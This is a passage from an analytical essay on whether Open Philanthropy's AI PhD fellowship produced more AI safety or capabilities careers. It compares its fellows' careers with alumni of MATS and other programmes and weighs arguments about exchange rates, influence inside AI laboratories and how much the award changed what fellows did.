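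This report classifies each fellow by a job or paper from after the award, and lists fellows with neither as unknown. Plans change during a PhD, so what a student hoped to do in 2018 is weak evidence of their later career. Burns, Jenner and Treutlein are classified by the jobs described above, which date from 2023 and 2025, and they may have moved since.

Two recounts test how much the rule matters. One counts by employer, putting everyone at a company that develops leading AI models under capabilities, whatever their job. The Future of Life Institute gives a reason to count this way. It considers it a "net negative for humanity" when one of its own fellows joins a company racing to build human-level AI, even on a safety team, unless the company pushes for strong binding regulation.

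Counting by published output classifies fellows by the work that other people have used most. This accounts for side effects such as those of MMLU, but it can give a single popular paper more weight than ten years of other research.

| Category | Main work | Employer | Most-used published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Capabilities | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
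| Unknown | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The ten fellows under safety are Perez, Hendrycks, Gleave, Burns, Raghunathan, Jenner, Treutlein, Jin, Chen and Anwar. The evidence for Chen and Anwar is more limited, consisting of one shared paper and their grants from the Future of Life Institute. The two under capabilities are Brown and Aidan Gomez.

Counting by employer moves Perez, Burns, Jenner and Treutlein from safety to capabilities. This changes the count from ten safety careers and two in capabilities to six of each. Hendrycks stays under safety because he runs a non-profit and was only an adviser to xAI.

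Counting by published work moves Hendrycks, Burns and Perez from safety to mixed, Hendrycks and Burns because of MMLU and MATH, and Perez because of retrieval-augmented generation. Five of the ten fellows with safety careers change column in at least one recount, and the other five, Gleave, Raghunathan, Jin, Chen and Anwar, never do.

### The 29 unknown careers

A fuller search would place many of the 29, most of whom have probably published since their awards. Until then, the ratio of ten to two is weak evidence about the whole fellowship, because well-known people are easier to place, and leaders in both safety and capabilities tend to be well known. A fellow who became a statistics professor would be less likely to be found.

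Open Philanthropy's profiles do at least show where the 29 were heading. This table applies the same categories to the research each profile describes.

| Research at the time of the award | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Safety (13) | Felix Berkenkamp, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Lydia T. Liu, Smitha Milli, Frances Ding, Leqi Liu, Peter Henderson, Meena Jagadeesan, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco, Maksym Andriushchenko |
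| Capabilities (4) | Chris Maddison, Michael Janner, Cody Coleman, Jared Quincy Davis |
| Mixed (6) | Ruth Fong, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Dami Choi, Jesse Mu, Qian Huang |
| Other research (6) | Jon Gauthier, Max Simchowitz, Alex Tamkin, Clare Lyle, Stanislav Fort, Daniel Kunin |

Some of these choices are debatable. Mu, for example, wanted to use language to make models easier to interpret and better at handling new data, so he is listed under "mixed". Kunin used ideas from physics to explain how neural networks learn, which could help safety or capabilities, so he is listed under "other research".

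The safety row is also broad. Six of its 13 members worked on safety, alignment or learning what people want. Berkenkamp, for instance, wanted robots to learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits, and Milli studied how a system could infer people's preferences when they behave irrationally. The other seven (Ilyas, Adebayo, Lydia Liu, Ding, Henderson, Jagadeesan and Andriushchenko) focused on reliability, robustness or fairness. A funder that cared only about large-scale risks might count all seven under other research.

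The 12 fellows with known careers give a rough check on how well profiles predict later work. Their profiles alone would have put eight under safety, one under capabilities (Brown) and three under mixed (Gomez, Perez and Anwar). All nine with a clear direction kept to it. Of the three mixed cases, Perez and Anwar went into safety and Gomez into capabilities. The group is small and unrepresentative, but profiles seem to predict later work when they show a clear direction.

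Two of the 41 fellows, or about 5%, are certainly in capabilities work. If the four in the capabilities row also stayed in it, the share would be 15%. If the six mixed fellows joined them, it would be 29%. The true figure could be higher still if people switched from safety, although none of the 12 did.

### Comparison with safety training programmes

MATS, the programme that listed Perez, pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control and 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

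That figure changes a lot depending on who is counted. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because the total included two people who had not finished the programme by the cut-off. Two more people in capabilities work replied late, and including them would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers the 4.1% figure misleading because it leaves out other alumni who also replied late.

The bigger problem is that 54% of alumni did not respond. MATS had about 157 alumni from those rounds, so about 85 are missing from the survey. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the overall share would be about 6%, four times the published figure. People who had left safety may also have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme.

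In 2026 one of MATS's leaders said the programme's longer-running career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS also reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% of alumni work in capabilities, seven times the survey's 1.4%. However, the 8 to 1 figure came from an online comment that didn't include the underlying data or define a capabilities role.

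Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers more programmes, drawing on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. When asked how many worked in capabilities, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, by counting staff at leading AI laboratories who were not explicitly on safety teams.

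Clay's estimate could wrongly include a lawyer or policy adviser at a laboratory, who does not build anything, and miss someone developing models at a small start-up. He estimates that his data cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because many never mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field had less reason to mention it. He used AI tools and his own quick judgement to decide who worked in safety, and describes the results as directional.

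A later MATS survey shows why employer counts need clear definitions. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025 and broke down 106 of them by the round people had attended. Depending on the round, 50% to 100% were at a "frontier lab" and 83% to 100% were at an AI safety organisation, so most respondents must be in both groups. MATS doesn't define either group, and its written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations than its table. The people counted at frontier labs may be largely safety staff, so that figure can't be used to estimate how many work on capabilities.

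The Open Philanthropy fellowship's minimum of 5% is close to Clay's 4.5%, but the fellowship's true figure could plausibly be well above that. Among fellows whose careers are known, five went into safety for every one who went into capabilities, compared with eight to one for MATS. Only two fellows are on the capabilities side, so one more would lower the fellowship's ratio to about three to one.

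The programmes also recruited different people. MATS applicants usually want to work in safety already, whereas Open Philanthropy asked PhD students only for an interest in AI's long-term impacts and let them choose their own research. We should therefore expect a larger share of its fellows to work on capabilities, even if the fellowship influenced them as much as MATS influenced its participants.

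## The case for charging capabilities careers to the fellowship

Open Philanthropy let its fellows choose their own research, so it could have expected some of them to work on capabilities. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous could also have expected some harm to follow. A safety funder can count that harm against the fellowship without showing that Open Philanthropy wanted it or that any fellow behaved badly.

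### The argument

1. Very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and the sooner it arrives, the less time people have to prevent one.
2. Money, prestige and contacts make talented researchers more productive, whatever they work on.
3. If a funder supports dozens of talented machine-learning students and lets them choose their own work, some will predictably choose capabilities.
4. So the funder should expect its grants to speed up AI at least slightly, and to do some harm.
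5. A funder should count every effect it can foresee, including those it doesn't want.
6. So the expected harm is a cost of the fellowship, whatever the funder intended.

Open Philanthropy accepted much of the first step. In an early review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it said it was plausible that people would build systems this century that could do many or even all human cognitive tasks. It thought the results could be extremely good but also dangerous. It was less sure about timing, and people still dispute whether faster progress is harmful at all.

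The funder's own staff have supplied evidence for the second step. In March 2026 Asya Bergal, who had advertised the fellowship's last round, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. *Capacity building* here means increasing the number of talented people who work on preventing global catastrophes. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that personal grants had settled his doubts about whether safety work was financially responsible. He was also motivated by knowing that somebody thought he was good enough to bet money on. He said Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop his ideas and found his first colleagues. Money, confidence and colleagues would presumably also help a student who wanted to build larger neural networks.

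The third step doesn't require Open Philanthropy to have known which fellows would work on capabilities. A car insurer can estimate how many customers will crash this year without knowing which ones. Open Philanthropy had better information than that about some fellows, since Aidan Gomez was already trying to scale up networks and Michael Janner's stated goal was to advance capabilities.

Counting unwanted effects is also common elsewhere. A health ministry that vaccinates a million children counts the few who will react badly, and usually goes ahead because the vaccine prevents far more illness than it causes. The fellowship could likewise do real harm and still be a very good use of money. The argument shows only that the harm is above zero. Its size depends on how much the awards changed anyone's work, and on how many additional capabilities researchers it would take to cancel the good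 done by one additional safety researcher.

The argument also covers only what Open Philanthropy could have expected at the time. In 2018 it could have foreseen some chance that Noam Brown would help build more powerful AI, but not that he would work on o1. Counting o1 itself against the fellowship means judging with hindsight, which is fair if the funder also uses hindsight for its successes. Nobody could have known in 2020 that Dan Hendrycks's organisation would persuade the heads of three leading AI laboratories to sign a statement about extinction. A funder that gives the fellowship some credit for that statement should also give it some blame for o1.

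### What happens when a funder counts large harms as zero

Hits-based giving can be sensible, but it goes wrong if the funder adds up the large successes and treats a grant that did serious damage as one that merely failed.

Suppose two hypothetical grants are the same size. Grant A pays for a course on AI safety, and Grant B gives a brilliant and ambitious young researcher five years of freedom. The points represent good or harm done to the world.

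| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50%, worth 20 points | 10%, worth 200 points |
| Chance of no effect | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of serious harm | none | 20%, costing 150 points |
| Expected score with harms set at zero | 10 | 20 |
| Expected score with harms counted | 10 | −10 |

Grant B has an expected gain of 20 points and an expected loss of 30, so the world would be better off without it. A funder that counts harms as zero would score it at 20, twice as high as Grant A, and would give it the same score even if the possible harm were ten times as large.

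The error grows with the number of grants. A funder that made 40 grants like B could expect four great successes, adding 800 points, and eight serious harms, subtracting 1,200. It would leave the world 400 points worse off, yet its list of successes would look better than that of a funder that made 40 grants like A and gained 400 points.

Venture capitalists can reasonably invest this way for their own profit, because they can lose only the money they put into a start-up. A philanthropist's grant can do other people harm that far exceeds the amount of the grant.

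Writers on *impact markets* have described the same problem. In an impact market, people who run a charitable project issue certificates for the good it does. Investors buy the certificates early, hoping that a philanthropist will pay more for them if the project succeeds. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) points out that a disastrous project's certificates are worth nothing, the same as those of a project that had no effect. Suppose a project will probably do harm but has a 10% chance of ending well, in which case its certificates will sell for $1 million. The certificates are worth about $100,000 today, even if every investor agrees that the project is a bad idea. The post lists shortening AI timelines and intensifying competition between AI laboratories among the harms that such projects might do.

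One proposed remedy is for philanthropists to pay no more than a project was worth in expectation when it began. A reckless project that got lucky would then earn nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt this would be enough, partly because people who know a project turned out well tend to underestimate how risky it was. A single careless buyer could also keep the price high. Commenters suggested requiring projects to post a deposit, which they would lose if they did harm, or to buy insurance against harm. Hypercerts, a system for issuing impact certificates, advises against paying for results afterwards where a project could do significant harm, because the system cannot impose penalties.

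Open Philanthropy paid its fellows in advance and had no certificates to sell, so it did not face an investor's temptation, but it could still make the same mistake when judging its grants. Bergal describes a 2023 survey that her team used to help evaluate them. The team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers, and 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. But the team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Someone who went through the same programmes and then left to build more powerful models would have been much less likely to receive the survey, so the survey was better at finding successes than harms.

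Bergal writes that capacity building can empower people who make things worse, and she counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. She judges that the benefits have been much larger, but the survey can't test that judgement because it was not designed to measure the harms.

### A fellowship that makes alumni pay

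The Future of Life Institute requires students who accept its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship to donate half their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they join one of the racing companies that the institute objects to. The condition names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and it applies even to fellows who join a safety team. The money must go to a charity that the fellow and the institute both accept.

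Suppose a former fellow joins one of these companies for $400,000 a year, with $250,000 in salary and $150,000 in stock and bonuses. The donation would be $200,000 a year, and after about 13 months the total donated would exceed $212,000, the average cost of an Open Philanthropy fellow.

Taxes make a large difference because the condition applies to pay before tax. If tax takes 35% and the whole donation is deductible, the former fellow keeps $130,000 a year, compared with $260,000 without the donation. If none of it is deductible, the fellow keeps $60,000.

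The condition makes moving to a laboratory much less attractive, but somebody who mainly wanted money could still gain by doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which carry the same condition, pay $80,000 a year. The laboratory job would leave $200,000 before tax, two and a half times as much.

The wording also sets no end date for the donations, since the two-year limit applies only to when a fellow takes the job. Taken literally, it would require someone who joined after 23 months and stayed for five years on the sample pay to give away $1 million, while someone who waited until the 25th month would owe nothing.

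The institute does not say when it added the condition. The current wording names xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, so it must date from that year or later. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein held both this fellowship and Open Philanthropy's from 2022, so they can't have agreed to this wording when they won their awards. Both later did safety research at companies named in the condition.

As those two careers show, the condition treats people very differently than a count based on their work would. A fellow who followed either path today could have to pay for doing safety research. Someone like Gomez might pay nothing, because the institute does not name Cohere and might not consider it to be racing towards superintelligence. The amount also depends on salary, so a well-paid safety researcher would pay more than a junior engineer training the company's next model.

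These results make more sense given that the institute wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest" and objects to the employer whatever the job. Someone who agrees would count Jenner's and Treutlein's careers against the Open Philanthropy fellowship as well as Brown's, but someone who thinks safety teams inside laboratories reduce risk would count Jenner's and Treutlein's as benefits.

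The institute also screens research at the start. It does not automatically accept work that makes AI more competent in general, and one of its examples is building agents that pursue goals in "partially observable environments". Poker is such an environment, so Brown's research would have needed a plan for reducing existential risk to qualify. That rule might have kept him out, but then the programme would have had no influence on him.

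The Future of Life Institute says on its *Fellowships* page that it will not take applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction. It gives no date for reopening and does not link the pause to the condition on jobs. It has not published figures on how many fellows have donated or turned down laboratory jobs, so it is unclear whether the condition works.

### Should safety field-building answer for the AI laboratories?

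The case for charging could extend well beyond individual careers. One commenter on Bergal's LessWrong post wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, "loosely construed", founded as a result of efforts to build the field of existential risk. The commenter argued that if those companies counted, the efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far, but added that it wasn't clear the companies should count.

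Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits as broadly. People worried about AI had built a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and others now turned to them to understand what was happening. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but he also found it "pretty plausible" that the field's overall effect was strongly negative.

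Bergal, posting as abergal, went further and said she was not persuaded that the record was negative, for reasons close to Habryka's. She doubted that the world would have gained much useful time if the laboratories had not sped up AI. She thought that without the movement, people would be facing the same risks "more blindly". She also expected capacity building to speed up AI much less in future than it had in the past, because so many other people now put money and effort into AI.

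Habryka's rule is right, but it does little to defend a single fellowship. DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when the fellowship began in 2018, and none of its 41 fellows founded Anthropic, so a funder should not blame the fellowship for those companies. For the same reason, a funder can't credit it with the safety movement's public record, most of which would exist without it. A programme that did more harm than good would be a mistake even if the movement around it had done enormous good.

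A critic can't fairly charge the fellowship for a company a fellow founded, such as Cohere, and then credit safety researchers only with their papers. If the account includes only the fellows' own research, Brown's work on o1 counts as capabilities and Ethan Perez's work on sleeper agents counts as safety. If it also includes organisations they founded, Cohere belongs in it, and so do the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. A still broader account would include what other people did in response, such as developers using Hendrycks's tests to improve their models, or governments taking extinction risk more seriously after the Center for AI Safety's statement.

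Two of Bergal's points also fit this fellowship poorly. She argued that most capacity-building programmes add far more to work on catastrophic risks than to AI capabilities, but most of the programmes she had in mind recruit people to work on those risks, and this fellowship did not. And if speeding up AI was easier in the past, when fewer people were working on it, a fellowship that ran from 2018 to 2022 could have done more harm. Bergal also recommends judging capacity building one intervention at a time, which is a good reason not to judge this fellowship by the movement's overall record alone.

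Habryka suggested judging programmes by the incentives in the places they send people. In his view, a bad programme mostly moves people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while a better one puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, with some regard for accuracy. He called this his best short version of a judgement he couldn't reduce to one sentence.

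The fellowship does reasonably well on this test during the PhD. It paid students to stay at universities, so they had less need for a company's money. Universities have their own incentives, including pressure to publish impressive results, but students could still build a career there by exposing a model's weaknesses.

The fellowship does worse on Habryka's test after the PhD. Its public terms offered fellows no job or further support outside the AI laboratories, which were hiring people with their skills. Six of the 12 fellows with known careers went to these laboratories. Four of those six did safety research, but the test covers incentives as well as job titles, and a laboratory can reward even excellent safety researchers, through stock and promotion, when its models get stronger.

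## The case for charging little or nothing

People who train safety researchers have faced the same criticism, and the fellowship's defenders can use their replies. One reply, if correct, would reduce the harm to zero. With others, defenders would concede some harm but weigh it against other considerations, such as the greater value of safety researchers, the influence of careful people inside AI laboratories, or the freedom that Open Philanthropy chose to give its fellows.

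### Students who would have worked in AI anyway

By 2023, critics were complaining that safety programmes encouraged talented people who ended up advancing capabilities. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) that most participants would have worked in AI even without MATS. The typical participant was already doing a master's degree or PhD in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

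This reply fits the fellowship even better, because all 41 fellows were doing PhDs or about to start them. Noam Brown and Aidan Gomez had already done important work in AI and would almost certainly have stayed in the field without the award.

But a student can stay in a field and still do different work. With five years of secure funding, they might finish a year sooner or pick a topic that an adviser's grant would not cover. Kidd's reply is about which field people choose, so it doesn't show that an award left their speed or topic unchanged.

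MATS also tried to put off people who weren't serious about safety. Kidd wrote that it paid much less than a typical participant could earn as an industry intern, advertised mainly through safety groups, and asked applicants to address complex questions about AI safety. Open Philanthropy, with its broader criteria, did less of this. Its stipend was well below a laboratory salary, but students were choosing between it and other PhD funding, so the amount probably deterred few who planned to join a laboratory later.

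The reply also reduces the credit the fellowship can claim. If Gomez would have had the same career anyway, perhaps Dan Hendrycks would have too. If the award accounts for a tenth of every fellow's later work, the fellowship is responsible for a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the good, and whichever was larger is still larger. To improve the balance, a defender has to show that the award changed safety careers more than capabilities careers. That is plausible, because a programme that gets students talking about AI risk seems more likely to move them towards safety than away from it.

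A defender might add that if Brown had not taken his job at OpenAI, someone else would have. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours considers this kind of argument fairly weak in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The person a company hires is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the laboratories are short of talent.

### How many capabilities researchers cancel one safety researcher

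The *exchange rate* is the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the good done by one added safety researcher. In 2023, Kidd put it at 5 to 10 for median researchers on both sides. He thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation", and that safety research had more easy discoveries left. In 2026, one of MATS's leaders, commenting on Asya Bergal's post about capacity building, put the rate closer to 100 but said 10 "isn't crazy".

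At any of these rates, two ordinary capabilities careers subtract very little. Even at a rate of 5, they would cancel less than half of one safety career.

Neither estimate came with a calculation, but another commenter on Bergal's post used invented numbers to show why the size of each field matters. In the example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. This increases capabilities research by 5% and safety research by 50%, even though the commenter thought it very pessimistic to assume that half the participants would go into capabilities.

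Whether that makes the world safer depends on what prevents a catastrophe. If powerful AI requires 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, 10,000 people would need ten years to build it.

| | Without the programme | With 500 more on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | 10 | 7 |
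| Years until powerful AI | 10 | 9.5 |
| Researcher-years of safety work by then | 10,000 | about 14,300 |

If what matters is how much safety research people finish before powerful AI arrives, the programme helps a lot. Powerful AI arrives almost six months sooner, but people finish 43% more safety research by then. That amount depends entirely on the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers, so the programme would break even if it added ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. This exchange rate of 10 is at the top of Kidd's range.

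If time itself is what matters, the programme could do harm. A parliament might need two years to pass a law, and a new regulator might need three more to hire and train inspectors. Another 500 safety researchers could improve the law but might not speed up either step. Someone who thinks governments are the main protection should care much more about the lost six months than about the ratio.

The age of the field affects the rate too. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. One more person adds 2.5% to a field of 40 but 0.1% to a field of 1,000. Capabilities research has also grown since 2017, though probably not 25-fold, so an early fellow who chose safety may have been worth more than Kidd's figures suggest.

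### Why a median researcher is a poor guide to Brown or Gomez

Kidd's remark about image generation justifies a high exchange rate for median researchers, but it implies a low one for the best. If 9,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers in the commenter's example contribute nothing towards powerful AI, adding more people like them does no harm. But the other 1,000 then do all the work towards powerful AI, and one more person like them would increase that work by a thousandth. One more safety researcher would also increase safety research by a thousandth, so the exchange rate for those 1,000 would be 1.

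It could be lower still for an exceptional researcher. 80,000 Hours describes talent as "heavy-tailed", meaning that top performers achieve far more than their peers. Suppose Brown has advanced AI as much as 100 median capabilities researchers. At an exchange rate of 10 capabilities researchers to one safety researcher, his work would cancel that of ten median safety researchers, which is the number of fellows known to have gone into safety. At a rate of 100 to one, it would cancel the work of one.

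Open Philanthropy chose its fellows very selectively, so the safety researchers among them aren't median either. Ethan Perez and Hendrycks may each be worth many ordinary safety researchers. For this fellowship, the relevant comparison is between the best safety researchers and the best capabilities researchers, and Kidd's estimates don't cover it.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours made a similar argument. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased the total by only 1/6,000. The argument assumes that every author matters equally. The adviser said it did not apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders", a group that would include Open Philanthropy.

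Sorting people into two groups is also a problem because safety researchers can speed up AI too. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers meant it to make models easier to steer, but it also made them much more useful and helped start the boom that followed ChatGPT. Kidd was "50-50" on whether the technique had sped up AI unnecessarily, and thought that someone else would soon have developed it. A single result like that could speed up AI more than the whole careers of many people in the capabilities group.

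### Influence from inside a laboratory

Another defence is that a capabilities researcher who understands the risks may make a laboratory safer, for example by objecting to a rushed release or supporting a safety team that needs more computing power. 80,000 Hours notes that people usually take criticism far more seriously when it comes from a high performer, so someone like Brown could have more influence than a junior safety researcher.

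Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued that leading AI companies are unusually well placed to set good practices for testing, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He named Perez as someone whose safety work at Anthropic seemed to him worth doing even if the company were doing more harm than good overall.

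But Perez works on safety. The argument excuses Brown's career only if it also applies to people whose main job is making models more capable, and 80,000 Hours advises against most jobs of that kind. It recommends some safety, policy and security roles at AI companies, but tells readers to avoid building more powerful models unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. It also says that wanting to influence the company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

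One risk it raises is that the influence may run the other way, since colleagues can gradually change a person's views and high pay can make it hard to leave. Carlsmith had the same concerns about himself. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to resign.

Some evidence suggests that employees can change what a company does. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and won "meaningful clarifications and commitments". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to describe how staff prevailed over one of the company's most senior leaders. Both sources may describe the same dispute, so they should not count as two successes.

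OpenAI's employees showed much greater power in 2023, when they threatened to leave after the non-profit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest. Altman returned and replaced the board. 80,000 Hours thinks these events cast doubt on whether the company's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. So employees can have a lot of influence without using it to make a company more cautious.

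Safety staff have also failed to get what they wanted. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it. The company then closed the team.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking out (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026; CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

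In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", so concern about safety was not limited to a few people. If OpenAI's account of the firings is right, the firings reveal little about how it treats dissent, but they could still make other employees more cautious about raising concerns.

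Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that a small number of committed employees can influence how a company develops AI, but that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the budgets. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic, arguing that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much and that a confidentiality agreement could stop that person from sharing a safety discovery outside the company.

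These cases suggest that employees have the most influence when many of them act together. That makes it harder to argue that the good a fellow might do inside a lab offsets their capabilities work. Anyone making that argument would need to point to a decision at OpenAI that went better because Brown was there.

Gomez runs Cohere, so he does not have to persuade a boss. He has called for guardrails on AI but has also challenged predictions of catastrophe, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the fellowship put an advocate for Open Philanthropy's concerns in charge of an AI company.

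### A price that Open Philanthropy accepted in advance

A defender can also say that the broad mandate Open Philanthropy gave its first class was worthwhile even though it led to some capabilities careers. Students who could choose their own work might produce better ideas, and that freedom might attract strong researchers who would have refused a stricter award.

Brown was working at Facebook by June 2019, and Gomez co-founded Cohere that year. Open Philanthropy probably knew by 2022 that some fellows were building more capable AI, yet it gave that year's class the same broad mandate in the same words. Its public pages don't list this as a downside of the program, so it may not have seen those careers that way at all.

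A loss still counts even if the funder accepted it in advance. Suppose a hospital pays to train 100 nurses and lets them work wherever they like afterwards, knowing that about 15 will leave for private clinics. The hospital has no reason to be angry with those 15, and the programme may still be worthwhile, but its accounts should show that it paid to train 100 nurses and kept about 85.

The hospital at least bears the loss from its own decision. If the fellowship brought dangerous AI closer, most of the people at greater risk had no say in the grants. Open Philanthropy couldn't accept that risk for them the way it could accept losing its own money.

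The broad mandate matters when comparing the fellowship with a stricter one. A funder that rejected everyone whose profile suggested both safety and capabilities work would have avoided Gomez but also lost Perez and Usman Anwar. With more careful screening, a funder might have told them apart, since the Future of Life Institute supported Anwar under its narrower rules. If no practical screen could have kept Perez and excluded Gomez, Gomez's career still counts against the fellowship, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy should have run the programme differently.

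### Which of these arguments can stand alone

The simplest argument for charging nothing for Brown's and Gomez's work is that they would have done it just as quickly without their awards. If that is true, the exchange rate, their influence on their companies and the terms of the fellowship make no difference.

The argument from the exchange rate works only if the fellowship added some safety research. If Perez and Hendrycks would have had the same careers without it, the fellowship added no safety researcher to offset even a small harm. The argument does not require Brown to have made OpenAI safer, and it would apply equally to a fellowship with strict rules.

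A defender can't consistently claim both that the fellowship had no effect on Brown and that it led him to promote caution at OpenAI. The two claims could both be partly true if the award changed how he thought about risk but not what he built or how quickly, but that would be hard to show.

The broad mandate explains why Open Philanthropy might have accepted some harm, but it doesn't show how much harm there was. A defender who cites it still needs evidence that the award changed little or that the resulting safety research outweighed the harm.

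### Bergal's overall judgement

In March 2026, Bergal wrote that her best guess was that work by groups focused on global catastrophic risks had been "very positive on net". She also expected most new capacity-building efforts to do well if thoughtful people who knew the field ran them.

She conceded that such work could misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or empower people who made things worse. She called these effects "real and material" and said she had heard arguments that the overall record was not positive, or that large parts of the work had been especially harmful. She mostly left those arguments aside because she wanted to encourage more people to do capacity building.

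Bergal has seen many of these grants up close, so her judgement deserves some weight. But she was recruiting for the kind of work her team funds, and the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

80,000 Hours likewise thinks that harmful outcomes from building the safety field are much rarer than good ones. It mentions the opposing view that the field has done mostly harm, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. Its agreement with Bergal is weaker evidence than it might seem, because she commented on drafts of its article and Coefficient Giving is its largest funder.

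## Did the fellowship change what its fellows did?

The fellowship's responsibility for Noam Brown's work on o1 depends on its *attribution share*, the fraction of a fellow's later career that would not have happened without the fellowship.

The attribution share can differ widely between people with identical careers. If a student planned to spend 20 years improving online advertising, but met someone at a fellowship gathering and spent those years on safety instead, the share is 100%. If another student was going into safety anyway and the award let them start a year sooner, the share is about 5%. Nobody can observe the career that didn't happen, so in practice the share is a guess about probabilities. A one-in-five chance that the award was decisive counts as a share of 20%.

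A list of careers can't show what fellows would have done without the fellowship because of the *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes caused by whom a programme picked rather than how it changed them. Suppose a programme picks ten students, eight of whom would have gone into safety anyway, and nine do. The programme can truthfully report that 90% of its alumni work in safety, although it changed only one career.

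The fellowship's selection rules make it hard to tell whether it changed what its fellows did. Open Philanthropy asked for an interest in AI's long-term impacts, so it picked students who would probably have studied such questions more than other students even without the money.

### Did safety careers owe more to the award?

The fellowship's defenders need the award to have changed safety careers more than capabilities careers, and there are some reasons to think it did. Brown and Aidan Gomez had built or helped invent important systems before they applied, and companies wanted people like them. Brown was a research scientist at Facebook within 13 months of his award, which left the fellowship little time to change his direction. Safety was a tiny field in 2018, so a student who cared about it may have needed money, colleagues and encouragement more.

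There is little sign that the fellowship brought many people into safety, because most of the fellows who went into it were already heading there. Only Ethan Perez's and Usman Anwar's profiles didn't show whether they would work on safety. Anwar also had a safety grant from the Future of Life Institute, so the fellowship is more likely to have redirected Perez's career. The award may still have helped the other eight work faster or stay in the field.

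The share could even be larger for capabilities work. A student determined to work on safety might have done so with worse funding, while an undecided student with a secure stipend might have used the freedom to try an ambitious idea for a new model. A stipend also makes it easier to take a risk on a start-up, and Gomez co-founded Cohere in the year of his award, but nothing public shows that the stipend mattered to him.

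The limited information about other funding supports the same conclusion. Dan Hendrycks also held a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, which pays for three years of a PhD. He acknowledged both fellowships in the MMLU paper. The Future of Life Institute was already paying half the cost of five fellows from the last class, and might have paid the rest. All six went into safety, and the money alone probably made less difference to them than it would have to a student with no other offer. This comparison is lopsided, because the institute funds only safety research and it is less clear what other funding Brown and Gomez could have had. Both were still strong enough that their universities would very likely have supported them.

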